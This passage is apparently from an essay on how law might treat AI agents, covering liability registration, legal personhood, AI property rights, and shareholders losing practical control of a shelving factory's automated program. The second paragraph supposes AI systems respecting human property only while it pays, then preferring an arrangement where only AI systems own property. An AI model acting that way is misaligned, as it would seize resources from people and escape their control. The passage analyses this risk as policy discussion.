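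Lawmakers could also require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for it, an option Hadfield and Koh discuss. But courts are often reluctant to hold someone liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. Lawmakers could instead make agents legal persons with their own assets, which courts could seize to compensate anyone the agents harmed. That would, however, create the independent machine owners that Murphy thought humanity need not worry about.

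Some legal scholars favor property rights for AI systems because systems that gain from trade have less reason to fight people. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would keep respecting existing rights only while they would lose more than they gained by switching to another arrangement, such as one in which only AI systems can own property. If they came to prefer such an arrangement, a human ore owner's legal claim to two-thirds of the steel would protect the owner only to the extent that people could enforce it.

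Owners can also lose practical control without any change in the law. Oxford Law Blogs warns that useful software could make managers and board members complacent, leaving the software effectively in charge of their companies. Suppose the shelving factory's shareholders let its program reinvest nine-tenths of the profit. They keep all their legal rights and can vote for a larger dividend next year. But if the program has spent the money on machines that can only make parts for other machines, no vote can make those machines produce shelves. The shareholders would have to sell the machines to other automated firms, and the proceeds would be useful only if someone still made things that people want to buy.
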